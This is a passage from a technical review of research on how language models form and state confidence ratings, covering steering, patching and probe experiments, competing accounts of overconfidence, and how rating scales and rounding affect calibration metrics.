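Most of the experiments tested Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, on trivia questions. The prompt showed a question and the model's earlier answer, followed by a newline. It then gave instructions to choose one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%). The prompt ended with the word "Confidence" and a colon, after which the model wrote a label. A token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the activations at the newline after the answer can't depend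 on the request for a rating. If they carry a confidence signal that affects the rating, the model must have formed that signal before the request.

To get a direction for steering, the researchers subtracted the average activations for 25 answers with the lowest rating from the average for 25 answers with the highest. All 50 answers were right, so the direction did not simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Adding it at the newline raised the ratings of other answers and subtracting it lowered them, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect peaked at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the newline or at the first token of the answer.

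The changes were small, at 6% or 15% of the overall size of the activations. The smaller change kept the activations within their normal range, and the larger one moved them slightly outside it. But equally large changes at the token after the newline had no effect, so general disruption probably doesn't explain the result.

Patching tests whether one location is enough to bring a rating back. The researchers first replaced the embeddings of the answer tokens with averages from other questions, which hid the answer from the model. Ratings that had been high fell to the lowest label. They then restored the original activations at a single token and layer, and measured how much of the lost confidence returned:

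$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{R_{\text{patched}} - R_{\text{corrupted}}}{R_{\text{original}} - R_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Restoring the activations at the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the drop in the confidence rating. For example, a rating that had fallen from 85% to 5% would return to about 24%. Restoring the activations at the next token recovered nothing. Restoring those at the final colon recovered nearly all of the drop at late layers, which is unsurprising because the model computes its output directly from them.

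In the reverse experiment, called noising, the researchers left the answer intact and replaced the activations at one location with their average across answers with high and low ratings. Replacing them at the newline partly disrupted the ratings, with the largest effect at layer 25, as did replacing them at the colon from about layer 30.

All of these results could also occur if the newline stored only the content of the answer and the model judged that content later. To test this, the researchers swapped newline activations between questions. In some swaps, one answer had a high confidence rating and the other had a low one. In control swaps, the two answers had similar ratings. If the newline stored only content, both kinds of swap should change the ratings by about the same amount. Instead, swaps between answers with different ratings moved each rating towards that of the other answer,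 and by more than ratings changed in the controls. The effect was largest at layer 26. The newline therefore carries something that the rest of the model uses as confidence, though it might be narrower than a judgement of the answer, such as how familiar the names in it are.

The last experiment cut connections between tokens. A token draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, and setting the attention weight between two tokens to zero stops the later one from drawing on the earlier one. Some tests used a short prompt to be answered with a digit from 0 to 9, and others used the full prompt with ten labels.

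| Prompt | Blocked connection | Ratings that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Short | From the colon to the question and answer | about 10% |
| Short | From the colon to the token after the newline (control) | about 10% |
| Short | From the colon to the newline, around layers 30 to 36 | about 21% |
| Short | From the newline to the answer, around layers 22 to 28 | about 20% |
| Full | From all later tokens to the newline | 20% |
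| Full | From all later tokens to the answer | 70% |
| Full | From all later tokens except the newline to the answer | 40% |

These results suggest that confidence information moves from the answer tokens to the newline in layers 21 to 25 or slightly later, then to the final colon in layers 30 to 35. The colon hardly needs direct access to the question or answer, which is evidence against the model computing its confidence from scratch at the colon.

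The model could still compute part of its confidence on request, at other tokens. In the full prompt, more than a hundred tokens of instructions separate the newline from the colon, and each of them can draw on the answer. When only the newline could draw on the answer, 40% of the ratings still changed. Some of this may be general disruption, since about 10% changed even in the control, but the later tokens seem to collect information that the newline does not pass on. Kumaran and colleagues call retrieval the dominant route, though not the only one. The 24% recovery and the 40% remaining change are evidence that this route exists, but they do not establish that it is dominant.

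It is also unclear whether the model evaluates its answers this way while writing them. In these experiments, the answer was already in the prompt, after a sentence telling the model that it would see a question and an answer it had provided before. That sentence doesn't mention confidence, but it may prompt the model to check the answer. Repeating the experiment in an ordinary conversation, with no hint that a rating will be requested, would show whether the evaluation is automatic.

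The main pattern also appeared with ratings from 0 to 100, with mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and in Qwen 2.5 7B. Magistral Small 24B, which reasons in writing before it answers, gave similar results for patching and swapping, but noising the newline had no effect. Probes showed that information about the rating accumulated during the reasoning and peaked at its last token, so the model could probably use that information when the newline was noised.

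*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) found that stated confidence depended much less on reasoning in two models that process images as well as text. Hiding up to three quarters of the reasoning tokens lowered stated confidence modestly, and hiding all of them raised it again. Average confidence can stay the same while individual ratings rise and fall, so this does not prove that the reasoning was irrelevant. But if the models had based their ratings on a review of their reasoning, hiding all of it should have lowered their confidence.

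### First-order and second-order confidence

A rating that the model forms early could still simply reflect how strongly it favoured its answer. Research on human decisions distinguishes first-order from second-order accounts of confidence. In a first-order account, the signal that produces the decision also sets the confidence. For example, a person comparing two arrays of dots who sees the left one as only slightly larger chooses it with low confidence. In a second-order account, confidence comes from a further evaluation that draws partly on other information. This allows people to detect their own errors, as when someone presses a key and immediately senses that it was the wrong one.

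Kumaran and colleagues used token probability as the first-order signal. Six summary statistics of the answer's token probabilities, including the average and the minimum, together explained 10% of the variation in ratings. Newline activations at layer 40 explained another 38%. In a separate analysis with a differently tuned probe, newline activations explained about 75% on their own. The exact share depends on the method, but either way newline activations predict the rating far better than token probabilities do.

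The figure of 10% is less damaging to the first-order account than it looks. When the model rated the same answers under two arrangements of the prompt, one set of ratings explained only 40% of the variation in the other. Two noisy measures of the same signal can also have little variation in common. Suppose that the strength of the evidence for an answer accounts for 40% of the variation in token probability and 25% of the variation in ratings, and that everything else is unrelated noise, such as the choice between two wordings. The share of variation that one then explains in the other is:

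$$r^2 = 0.40 \times 0.25 = 0.10$$

The result therefore shows that ratings don't simply restate token probabilities, but both could still depend on the same evidence.

The researchers also intervened at the colon just before the answer, where the activations determine the answer's first token. Steering, patching and noising there left the ratings unchanged. They take this to support a second-order account, since the signals that produce the answer seem not to influence the rating. But the answer was already in the prompt, so no change at that colon could have altered it, and the model could evaluate it afresh at later tokens. Even on a first-order account, ratings could depend at most on the earlier activations that lead to the token probabilities, because the model computes the probabilities themselves after the last layer, where later tokens have no access to them.

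Error detection is better evidence for a separate evaluation. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) predicted whether a model would change its answer. The baseline combined the model's stated confidence, its token probabilities, its verdict on whether the answer was right, and how reliably it recalled the answer across 20 samples. Adding a probe at the newline raised the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.958, so the newline contained information about possible errors that none of those measures captured.

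If the model evaluates its finished answer, its confidence ratings should be better after answering than before. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* found this in nearly every setting it tested, both for calibration and for how well the ratings predicted which answers were right. The improvements were mostly modest, and were largest in mathematics, where working through a solution reveals most about how hard the problem is.

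### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar call the gap between stated confidence and accuracy a "readout failure", in which the model has the information for a good rating but does not use it. Their main evidence is that the probes for accuracy and stated confidence are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 at every layer of Qwen2.5 7B.

Such probes can still give correlated readings. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the two sets of weights, and the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary together, the correlation is:

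$$r = \frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1)(w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2)}}$$

A model could have just two activations, each with a variance of 1, that correlate at 0.9. If one probe reads only the first, with weights (1, 0), and another reads only the second, with weights (0, 1), the cosine between the probes is 0, but their readings correlate at 0.9.

Chance would also produce a cosine near zero. Each layer of Qwen2.5 7B has about 3,600 activations, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about ±0.02. We can therefore conclude very little from a value below 0.04 alone.

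Miao and Ungar anticipated part of this objection. They found the ten directions that best predicted accuracy and the ten that best predicted stated confidence, then looked for combinations of the top five from each set whose readings were most closely correlated. The highest correlation at any layer was 0.40, and at most layers it was between 0.23 and 0.36. The confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power after they removed the ten accuracy directions. These tests compare readings as well as angles, so they are much better evidence than angles alone that the two signals vary separately.

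That separation, however, may only restate the problem. If stated confidence barely correlates with accuracy across questions, then the readings of accurate probes for the two must also barely correlate. This would be true whether the model had an estimate of its accuracy and failed to use it, or had no such estimate and the probe constructed one from facts about the question.

An accuracy probe may read the model's opinion of its answer rather than whether the answer is correct. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) examined cases where a model misjudged its own answer. In four models with up to 14 billion parameters, probes trained on correctness often scored wrong answers that the model endorsed above right answers that it rejected. If Miao and Ungar's probe behaves the same way, the signal missing from the stated number is the model's opinion of its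 chances of being right, which is less reliable than knowledge of its accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because their probe read activations from before the model answered.

#### Rating and solving in the same response

Miao and Ungar also compared two simpler directions, each a difference between average activations. One led from questions with low stated confidence to those with high stated confidence, and the other from questions the model usually got wrong to those it usually got right. When the model only rated its confidence, the cosine between the two directions reached +0.26. When it also solved the problem in the same response, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model wrongly treats the effort of solving a hard problem as a sign of engagement, which inflates its confidence.

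That explanation is doubtful because the researchers took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning that could contaminate them. They had instructed the model to rate its confidence first and then solve the problem. The instruction to solve the problem must have changed the activations in some other way, perhaps because the model was already preparing its solution.

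A negative cosine also does not mean the model states less confidence when it is more likely to be right. For example, both directions could mostly reflect a large difference between the activations for long and short problems. Comparing stated confidence with accuracy under each prompt would show directly whether solving the problem makes the rating worse.

#### What the steering direction changes

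The steering experiments show that a single direction can change the stated number over a wide range. In Mistral 7B, average confidence on mathematics problems was 23% at a steering strength of −0.75, 65% without steering and 99% at +0.75. A direction that Miao and Ungar computed from mathematics problems also worked on other subjects. In Llama 3.1 8B, it moved average confidence on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 19% to as low as 4% or as high as 76%. The effect was much smaller in Qwen2.5 7B, where average confidence on the same test ranged from 58% to 69%. Directions from the base models also worked in the versions trained to follow instructions.

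The way the researchers built the direction helps explain what it does. They asked the model to rate the same problems under 11 prompts, most of which had an added note. One note described the model as extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities, and another described it as a capable problem solver. The researchers then compared high and low ratings of the same problem. The notes could not change how hard the problem was, so they probably changed how the model chose a number. They resemble the false label in the experiment where people were told that a set of 25 dots contained 30. That label changed the response mapping but not discrimination.

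The strength of the steering is another reason to treat the direction as weak evidence about how ratings normally arise, although the direction is useful for correcting them. At a strength of 0.75, the change was three quarters as large as the activations themselves, compared with 6% or 15% in the experiments on Gemma. The researchers also applied it while the model was writing its rating, and a change that large at that stage can control the number without affecting any estimate of accuracy.

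The misplaced cut-off that Villuri and colleagues found in logic problems shows that a readout can fail without separate directions. They also found a different failure when the 4-billion-parameter model had to reply with arbitrary letters instead of "yes" and "no". One order of the options gave an AUROC of 0.03, which means the model separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but attached the wrong letter to each. A stated confidence could go wrong in any of these ways, and each would need a different remedy.

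### Ready to commit or likely to be right

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, a later paper by Kumaran, questions whether stated confidence is an estimate of accuracy. A model answered a question, then rated its confidence in a separate call. In a third call, it received its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or abstain. The first two calls did not mention this choice, so it could not affect the answer or the rating.

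Kumaran calculated how well each measure of confidence predicted abstention and how well it predicted correctness, both as AUROC, and took the difference:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

In the main experiment, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B answered two sets of multiple-choice questions without written reasoning. The token probability for each answer was the probability of the option the model chose.

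| Measure | AUROC for correctness | Range of $\Delta$ | Median $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated as one of ten labels | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 | +0.13 |
| Confidence stated as a number | 0.51 to 0.68 | −0.05 to +0.25 | +0.20 |
| Token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 | +0.02 |

Stated confidence predicted abstention considerably better than correctness. Token probability predicted the two about equally well, and was the best of the three at predicting correctness. The gap for stated confidence also appeared in 15 of 16 tests of models that reason in writing, and with a more neutral request that omitted a warning to be careful. (In those reasoning models, stated confidence sometimes predicted correctness better than token probability did, probably because the model had settled on its answer well before writing it.)

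A positive gap does not by itself show that stated confidence measures something other than the chance of being right. Suppose a model's estimate of that chance is perfectly calibrated, at 80% for 500 answers and 40% for another 500, and the model abstains whenever the estimate is below 60%. The estimate predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1 but correctness with an AUROC of only 0.71, because 100 of the 80% answers are wrong and 200 of the 40% answers are right. The gap is +0.29, larger than any in the table, even though the model reports its estimate honestly and acts on it sensibly.

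Kumaran recognises this and offers a second test, which removes from stated confidence everything that token probability can predict and examines the remainder. Kumaran argues that if stated confidence is just a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder is noise and should predict neither abstention nor correctness. For ratings given as labels, the remainder predicted abstention with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49). Kumaran concludes that stated confidence includes a separate readiness to commit.

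The argument works only if the noise arises when the model writes the rating and has no effect on its later choice. But an error in the model's internal estimate could affect both. For example, two answers might have the same token probability and the same 60% chance of being right, while the model estimates 50% for the first and 80% for the second. If it gives those estimates as its ratings and abstains only on the first, the variation in ratings that token probability doesn't explain will predict abstention but not correctness, as in the experiment. The results are therefore also compatible with a miscalibrated internal estimate that the model reports faithfully and acts on.

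In some cases, the remainder predicted correctness worse than chance, meaning that answers with a lower remainder were right more often. The remainder is therefore unlikely to be evidence about correctness that token probability missed. But a systematic error, such as overconfidence on questions with familiar names, would produce the same result.

#### The same token inside the model

Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B at the token right after the answer, which corresponds to the newline in the earlier experiments. A probe for the later choice reached an AUROC of 0.94, and a probe for correctness reached 0.66. At the end of the question, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53. So most of the information about the choice appeared only after the answer, but before the prompt introduced the choice.

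The difference between 0.94 and 0.66 is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model's activations determine its choices but not which answers are true. The same applies to the probes that predicted refusals better than correctness. The distribution of readings from the probe for the later choice is more informative. The readings fell into two distinct clusters, and the smaller one contained 15.7% of the answers, almost the same as the abstention rate of 15.3%. A graded estimate of accuracy would more naturally produce a continuous spread, though it could also form two clusters if the model knew most answers well and had little idea about the others.

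To test for a causal link, Kumaran computed one direction for stated confidence and one for token probability, then removed the part of the first that it shared with the second. Steering Gemma 4 towards low confidence along the remaining direction made it abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model seldom abstained anyway. These results are fairly good evidence that stated confidence and the decision whether to answer have a common source. They don't settle what that source represents, since lowering an estimate of accuracy should also make a model abstain.

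The two directions were also less distinct than the behaviour suggests. Their cosine similarity was between 0.35 and 0.48 in the relevant layers of Gemma 4, and about 0.80 in Gemma 3. Kumaran did not try to separate them in Gemma 3, because so little would have been left. Stated confidence and token probability may therefore be much more closely related in some models than in others.

### Components that raise the number

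None of this explains why stated confidence is usually too high. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that inflate it. They studied 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 on three sets of factual questions. The models answered each question, then rated their confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

A written number changes in steps, which makes it hard to trace small influences. So the researchers measured how far the model's scores for high numerals, such as 80 and 90, exceeded its scores for low ones, such as 10 and 20. They took wrong answers with high confidence, replaced each with the right answer, and kept the cases in which confidence then fell sharply. They then estimated how much each of the model's connections contributed to the difference by comparing the activations before and after the replacement.

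A small part of the model accounted for most of the effect. In Qwen, 3,000 of about 528,000 connections were enough to reproduce at least 70% of it. Removing the top 3,000 connections eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numerals across the two models. The most important components were in the middle and late layers, mainly layers 24 to 35 of 36 in Qwen, and they acted at the last token of the prompt, just before the number. Within each model, mostly the same components produced the effect on all three sets of questions. Suppressing ten of them substantially reduced overconfidence.

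A control experiment tested whether these components respond to the truth of an answer. Qwen had wrongly answered "architect" to a question about a person's occupation. The researchers replaced this with the right answer, the same answer in other words, a plausible wrong answer, or an unrelated phrase.

| Replacement for "architect" | Average change in the preference for high numerals |
|---|---|
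| "politician" (right) | −8.50 |
| "political leader" (right) | −8.24 |
| "priest" (plausible but wrong) | −7.71 |
| "board game" (unrelated) | −8.68 |

Confidence fell by about the same amount each time. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model is confident in the answer it gave, whether or not that answer is true. The fall after "politician" doesn't prove this, since a model that classifies the person as an architect should assign low confidence to any other occupation. The result for "board game" is stronger evidence. A model that evaluates how well an answer fits the question should assign much lower confidence to "board game" than to "priest", which is at least an occupation, but the difference was small.

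The researchers tested only cases they had selected because the right answer lowered Qwen's confidence. In other cases, the right answer raised it through a different set of components, and the two sets shared none of their ten most important components. Qwen's ratings are therefore sometimes sensitive to whether an answer is correct. The selected cases show one mechanism of overconfidence, but they don't show how much of the model's overall confidence it explains.

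The components also differed from those that retrieved the answer, with only about three of the ten most important in common. Teplica and colleagues found that a probe's estimate of accuracy depends largely on the components that produce the answer. If both results hold for the same model, the information a probe reads and the number the model writes come from partly different components, as the account of a failed readout predicts. But the two teams studied different models with different methods, so the comparison is indirect.

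### How the accounts fit together

The self-evaluation and failed-readout accounts conflict less than their descriptions suggest. Miao and Ungar asked for the rating before the model had answered, so there was no newline after an answer from which the model could retrieve an evaluation. A model might report its evaluation of a finished answer quite well and still be poor at predicting whether it can solve a problem. The accounts would conflict if an accuracy probe at the newline predicted correctness clearly better than the stored signal that controls the rating, because the model would then have had better information at the same point and failed to use it.

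Self-evaluation and readiness to commit are harder to reconcile, because they are competing descriptions of the same signal. Kumaran and colleagues describe the activations after the answer as an evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. In the later paper, Kumaran describes them as a readiness to commit that is only loosely related to whether the answer is correct. If the second description is right, a stated confidence of 90% is an unfaithful report, because it is expressed as a chance of being right but mainly reflects readiness to commit.

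The components that inflate the stated confidence probably act after the model retrieves its evaluation. In Gemma 3, the signal reached the final colon about halfway through the layers, whereas the inflating components in Qwen were mostly in the last third. A model could form an imperfect evaluation at the newline, retrieve it at the colon, and then push the number upwards just before writing it. The stated number would then combine a miscalibrated internal estimate from the first step with a mapping distortion from the last. This is a conjecture until someone traces both stages in the same model.

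Two changes to the prompt could distinguish between the main accounts. One is to raise the penalty for a wrong answer while keeping the question and answer the same. The other is to add reliable evidence that the answer is wrong. The table shows what each account predicts for the stated confidence.

| Change | Self-evaluation | Failed readout | Readiness to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher penalty for a wrong answer | No change | No change | Falls |
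| Reliable evidence against the answer | Falls | Little change | Falls |

Both changes would have to come before the answer in the prompt, so that the activations at the newline could reflect them. Researchers would also have to check that the higher penalty makes the model abstain more often, which would rule out models like those in Moon's experiments that barely responded to the stakes. For the second change, they would have to check that an accuracy probe's reading falls. Otherwise, an unchanged rating might only mean that the evidence had no effect on the model.

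If the rating did fall as the penalty rose, researchers could test where the change arose by taking the newline activations from the high-penalty prompt and inserting them into the same prompt with a low penalty. If the rating fell again, the stored signal would itself depend on the stakes, as the readiness account predicts. If it stayed the same, the penalty would probably have changed how the model turns its evaluation into a number, much as a person might give a more cautious figure when a mistake would have serious consequences.

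## Testing what the response scale does to the number

Researchers can study the response mapping without looking inside a model. They keep the questions fixed, change only the scale on which the model rates its confidence, and check whether the stated numbers move as a shared internal magnitude requires. If that magnitude is $m$, between 0 and 1, and the scale runs from $l$ to $u$, a faithful linear mapping gives:

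$$R = l + (u-l)\,m$$

An answer rated 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 should therefore get 16 on a scale from 0 to 20 and about 58 on a scale from 0 to 73. The table compares this with two other ways a model might respond.

| Scale | Rescales exactly | Rescales, then rounds to a multiple of five | Has a habit of writing "80" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 | 16 | 15 | 80 (outside the scale) |
| 0 to 73 | 58 | 60 | 80 (outside the scale) |
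| 3 to 38 | 31 | 30 | 80 (outside the scale) |
| 60 to 100 | 92 | 90 | 80 (the midpoint) |

Researchers need to compare the ratings question by question, not just on average. A model that always wrote a number 80% of the way up the scale would seem from its averages to rescale exactly, although it had estimated nothing. The small Qwen models that Ghosh and colleagues tested did badly on the question-by-question comparison, but larger models may do better. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) compared ratings across several prompts, including one with a 0 to 1 scale and one with a 0 to 10 scale, and found that the ratings agreed more closely in larger models.

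### Clustering on a few numbers

The most extensive test of scales is in *Beyond 0–100* by Dai and Wang (2026). They gave six main models questions from MMLU, GSM8K (mathematical word problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The models had to state their confidence as a whole number, on scales that all ran from "no confidence" to "absolute certainty". On the usual 0–100 scale, three numbers made up 78% to 92% of each model's ratings.

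| Model | Most common number (share of answers) | Accuracy of those answers | Share of the three most common numbers | Different numbers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42%) | 85% | 85% | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68%) | 79% | 92% | 17 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (36%) | 79% | 78% | 28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (39%) | 76% | 82% | 24 |
| Qwen3 235B | 95 (51%) | 83% | 89% | 19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 100 (56%) | 71% | 90% | 15 |

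Some of these figures conflict with others in the same paper. Ratings stop at 100, so a model that gives 100 to most of its wrong answers can't rank its right answers above them. Given the shares and accuracies that Dai and Wang list for each set of questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's average AUROC could be at most about 0.64, but they report 0.79. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the 79% accuracy may be unreliable.

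The clustering itself is well supported, because studies of other models find it too. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6-sol rated almost all its answers 90 or more. In one condition, 123 answers in this range averaged 98.5% confidence, but only 83% of them were right. Claude Fable 5 spread its ratings more widely, and its 97 answers in the same range averaged 94.5% confidence and were 95% accurate. Ratings can therefore cluster near the top of the scale without being badly calibrated.

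The most common confidence rating can also fall below the nineties. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had models from seven providers score texts and rate their confidence in each score from 0 to 1. About 30% of the confidence ratings were exactly 0.80. The task and the scale both differ from Dai and Wang's, so this comparison can't show which of them changed the most common rating.

Dai and Wang suggest that models prefer round numbers because these are common in training text. As evidence, they report that two models put 92% to 94% of the probability for their ratings on multiples of five. This measures the preference but does not show where it comes from. Frequency also does not seem to be the whole explanation. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), models chose a number freely from a range. Base models, which have had no training to follow instructions, chose multiples of ten about as often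 as chance predicts, and models with such training avoided them. A general preference for common numerals should have appeared in this task too.

Rounding may instead be something models do when they estimate or divide up a quantity, as people do. *One Size Fits None* (2026) found that when models gave investment advice without searching the web, 89% to 100% of the percentages they recommended were multiples of five.

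### Irregular, shifted and coarser scales

Dai and Wang's irregular scales help show where the rounding happens. A model that had settled on 90%, 95% or 100% internally and then rescaled exactly would write 66, 69 or 73 on the scale from 0 to 73, none of which is a multiple of five. Yet 71% to 83% of the models' ratings on this scale were multiples of five, compared with about 20% if they had used every number equally often. The models therefore seem to round when they choose the numeral, as part of the response mapping. Their internal estimates could be much finer than the numbers they state.

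The models followed a scale from 3 to 38 less reliably. Between 9% and 21% of the ratings fell clearly outside it, which suggests that the models sometimes still answered on the usual scale. Most ratings were within the limits, so this can't explain all the results.

Raising the bottom of the scale from 0 to 20 hardly changed Dai and Wang's results, but raising it to 60 had a large effect. On the scale from 0 to 100, the middle 90% of GPT-5.2's ratings covered about 12 points. On the scale from 60 to 100, they would have covered 5 points if the model had rescaled them exactly, and 12 if it had ignored the change. They covered about 3, close to the top. All six models' ratings were closer together than exact rescaling would have made them. The ratings on both scales could still come from the same internal magnitude, but only if the response mapping changed its shape as well as its limits,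 whereas the human response grid kept its shape after a simple shift.

A model that rounds its ratings to multiples of five on a scale from 0 to 100 loses no precision by switching to a scale from 0 to 20, because either way it has 21 possible values. GPT-5.2 spread its ratings more evenly on the shorter scale. On MMLU, their entropy, which measures this spread, rose from 1.48 to 2.85 bits, equivalent to going from about three equally common ratings to about seven.

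However, GPT-5.2 didn't simply convert its old ratings to the shorter scale. On the scale from 0 to 100, it had given 95 to 41% of its MMLU answers, and a straight conversion would have turned each of these into 19. The other 59% could not account for all the multiples of five on the shorter scale, which made up 61% of its ratings there. So at least a few of the old 95s must have become numbers such as 15 or 20.

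A model may leave some options unused even when the scale is shortened further. When *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) gave Qwen3 32B a scale from 0 to 9, the model's ratings still fell on only a few values.

### What rounding destroys

Suppose a model gives 100 answers at each of three internal estimates, 62%, 71% and 93%, and the estimates are perfectly calibrated. One response mapping turns all three into 95, and another turns them into 80, 90 and 95.

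| | Internal estimate | All stated as 95 | Stated as 80, 90 and 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 of 100 right | 62 | 95 | 80 |
| 71 of 100 right | 71 | 95 | 90 |
| 93 of 100 right | 93 | 95 | 95 |
| AUROC | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

A reader who sees only "95" cannot tell which of the three estimates produced it, so the best available correction is to replace every 95 with 75, the overall accuracy. The numbers 80, 90 and 95 are also too high, but they keep the order of the estimates, so recalibration can restore the original values. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves that, in general, a strictly increasing change to the ratings leaves AUROC the same.

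Many small models come close to rating every answer 95. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) asked seven models 524 trivia questions each. On average, 91.7% of the ratings were 95 or higher, and two of the models never gave a rating below 50. AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.68, so the few lower ratings carried some information.

The internal magnitude may vary much more than these ratings do. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that probes typically reach an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where small models' stated confidence predicts correctness at close to chance level. As with other correctness probes, this shows that the activations contain useful information, but not that the model has an estimate and loses it by rounding.

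Near-constant ratings can also make larger models seem better at judging their own accuracy. Shen tested eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on science questions and TruthfulQA. Median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% in every test, while accuracy ranged from 22% to 92%. The larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy was closer to the high confidence that all the models stated. The highest AUROC was only 0.66.

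### Separating sensitivity from the use of the scale

Psychologists have a measure, called meta-d′, that aims to separate how well confidence tells right answers from wrong ones from how a person uses the scale. It starts with a task that has two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative. The evidence in each sentence is a point on a line, and the points for positive and negative sentences form two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. The distance between the centres of the curves is called d′:

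$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

$H$ is the share of positive sentences that the model calls positive, $F$ is the share of negative sentences that it calls positive, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If $H$ is 84% and $F$ is 16%, d′ is about 2.

This distance limits how good the confidence ratings can be. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give the extreme case of a person who performs at chance. All the right answers are lucky guesses, so the person has no way to tell them from the wrong ones. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the confidence ratings that a person actually gave. Dividing it by the real d′ gives the efficiency ratio:

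$$M = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

If d′ is 2 but the ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer with a d′ of 1.6, the ratio is 1.6/2, or 0.8. A ratio of 1 means that the ratings reflect all the information behind the answers.

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied the method to tasks suited to it. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium judged whether sentences were positive or negative, whether they came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed the word "the". Each model judged at least 10,000 sentences per task and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90.

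The study also shows why AUROC alone can mislead. Across models and tasks, AUROC rose and fell with d′ (rank correlation 0.9). DeepSeek had a higher AUROC when judging sentiment than Mistral had when telling speech from writing, because the task was easier for it. But DeepSeek's efficiency ratio was lower, meaning that its ratings used less of the available information.

The ratio also has weaknesses. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, found no clearly better measure, but the ratio still depended somewhat on how confident people were in general. The ratio can also change because its denominator, d′, changes. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) tested one model with its weights stored at two levels of precision. Four subjects ranked in the same order by AUROC in both versions, but their rankings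 by the ratio were uncorrelated between versions, because d′ had changed by different amounts in different subjects.

#### Is a scale from 0 to 20 better?

Dai and Wang recommend the scale from 0 to 20 because the average efficiency ratio was 0.82 on that scale and 0.76 on the scale from 0 to 100. All seven models they compared, the main six plus Llama 3 8B, had a higher ratio on the shorter scale. The advantage persisted in the models they retested with random sampling and different prompts.

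The problem is how Dai and Wang define d′. It describes a two-way decision, but their questions have four options or require a worked-out number. They instead take the share of right answers with confidence above a cut-off as $H$ and the share of wrong answers above it as $F$. They calculate meta-d′ from the same two shares, with a cut-off at 90% or 95% of the scale. According to their formulas, d′ and meta-d′ both measure how well stated confidence separates right from wrong answers, and differ only in the cut-off. If the cut-offs were the same, their ratio would always be 1.

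Cacioli used a similar ratio in early versions of the token-probability study described above, but later withdrew it for this reason. When both parts of the ratio come from the same table of confidence and correctness, its value depends mainly on the shapes of the distributions. In Cacioli's data, the ratio closely followed a measure of whether confidence varied more among right answers or wrong ones.

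Dai and Wang's figures show that their d′ can change with the response scale even when a model's accuracy does not. Dividing meta-d′ by the ratio gives Llama 4 Maverick a d′ of about 1.81 on the scale from 0 to 5 and 2.01 on the scale from 0 to 100, although its accuracy was 76% on both. A 90% cut-off for high ratings also admits different ratings on different scales. On a scale from 0 to 10, only 10 counts as high, while on a scale from 0 to 100, 95 counts as well as 100. On the scale from 60 to 100, 95 is only 87.5% of the way up, so it does not count as high.

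The comparison between 0–20 and 0–100 is fairer in this respect, because 19 and 20 on the first scale correspond to 95 and 100 on the second. Average meta-d′ rose from 1.51 to 1.59 on these scales. This may be a small but real improvement in discrimination at one cut-off, but it does not show that the models used more of what they knew. Reporting AUROC for both scales would be a better test.

Dai and Wang also found better calibration on the shorter scale, but most of that improvement depends on how they grouped the ratings. With bins of equal width, GPT-5.2's calibration error on MMLU fell from 0.082 to 0.054. With bins containing equal numbers of answers, it fell only from 0.051 to 0.048. Llama 4 Maverick showed the same pattern. These results give little reason to expect a large benefit from a scale of 0 to 20, although trying one requires no extra work.

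For questions without a two-way decision, Cacioli replaced the ratio with a measure from information theory:

$$\frac{I(\text{correctness};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correctness})}$$

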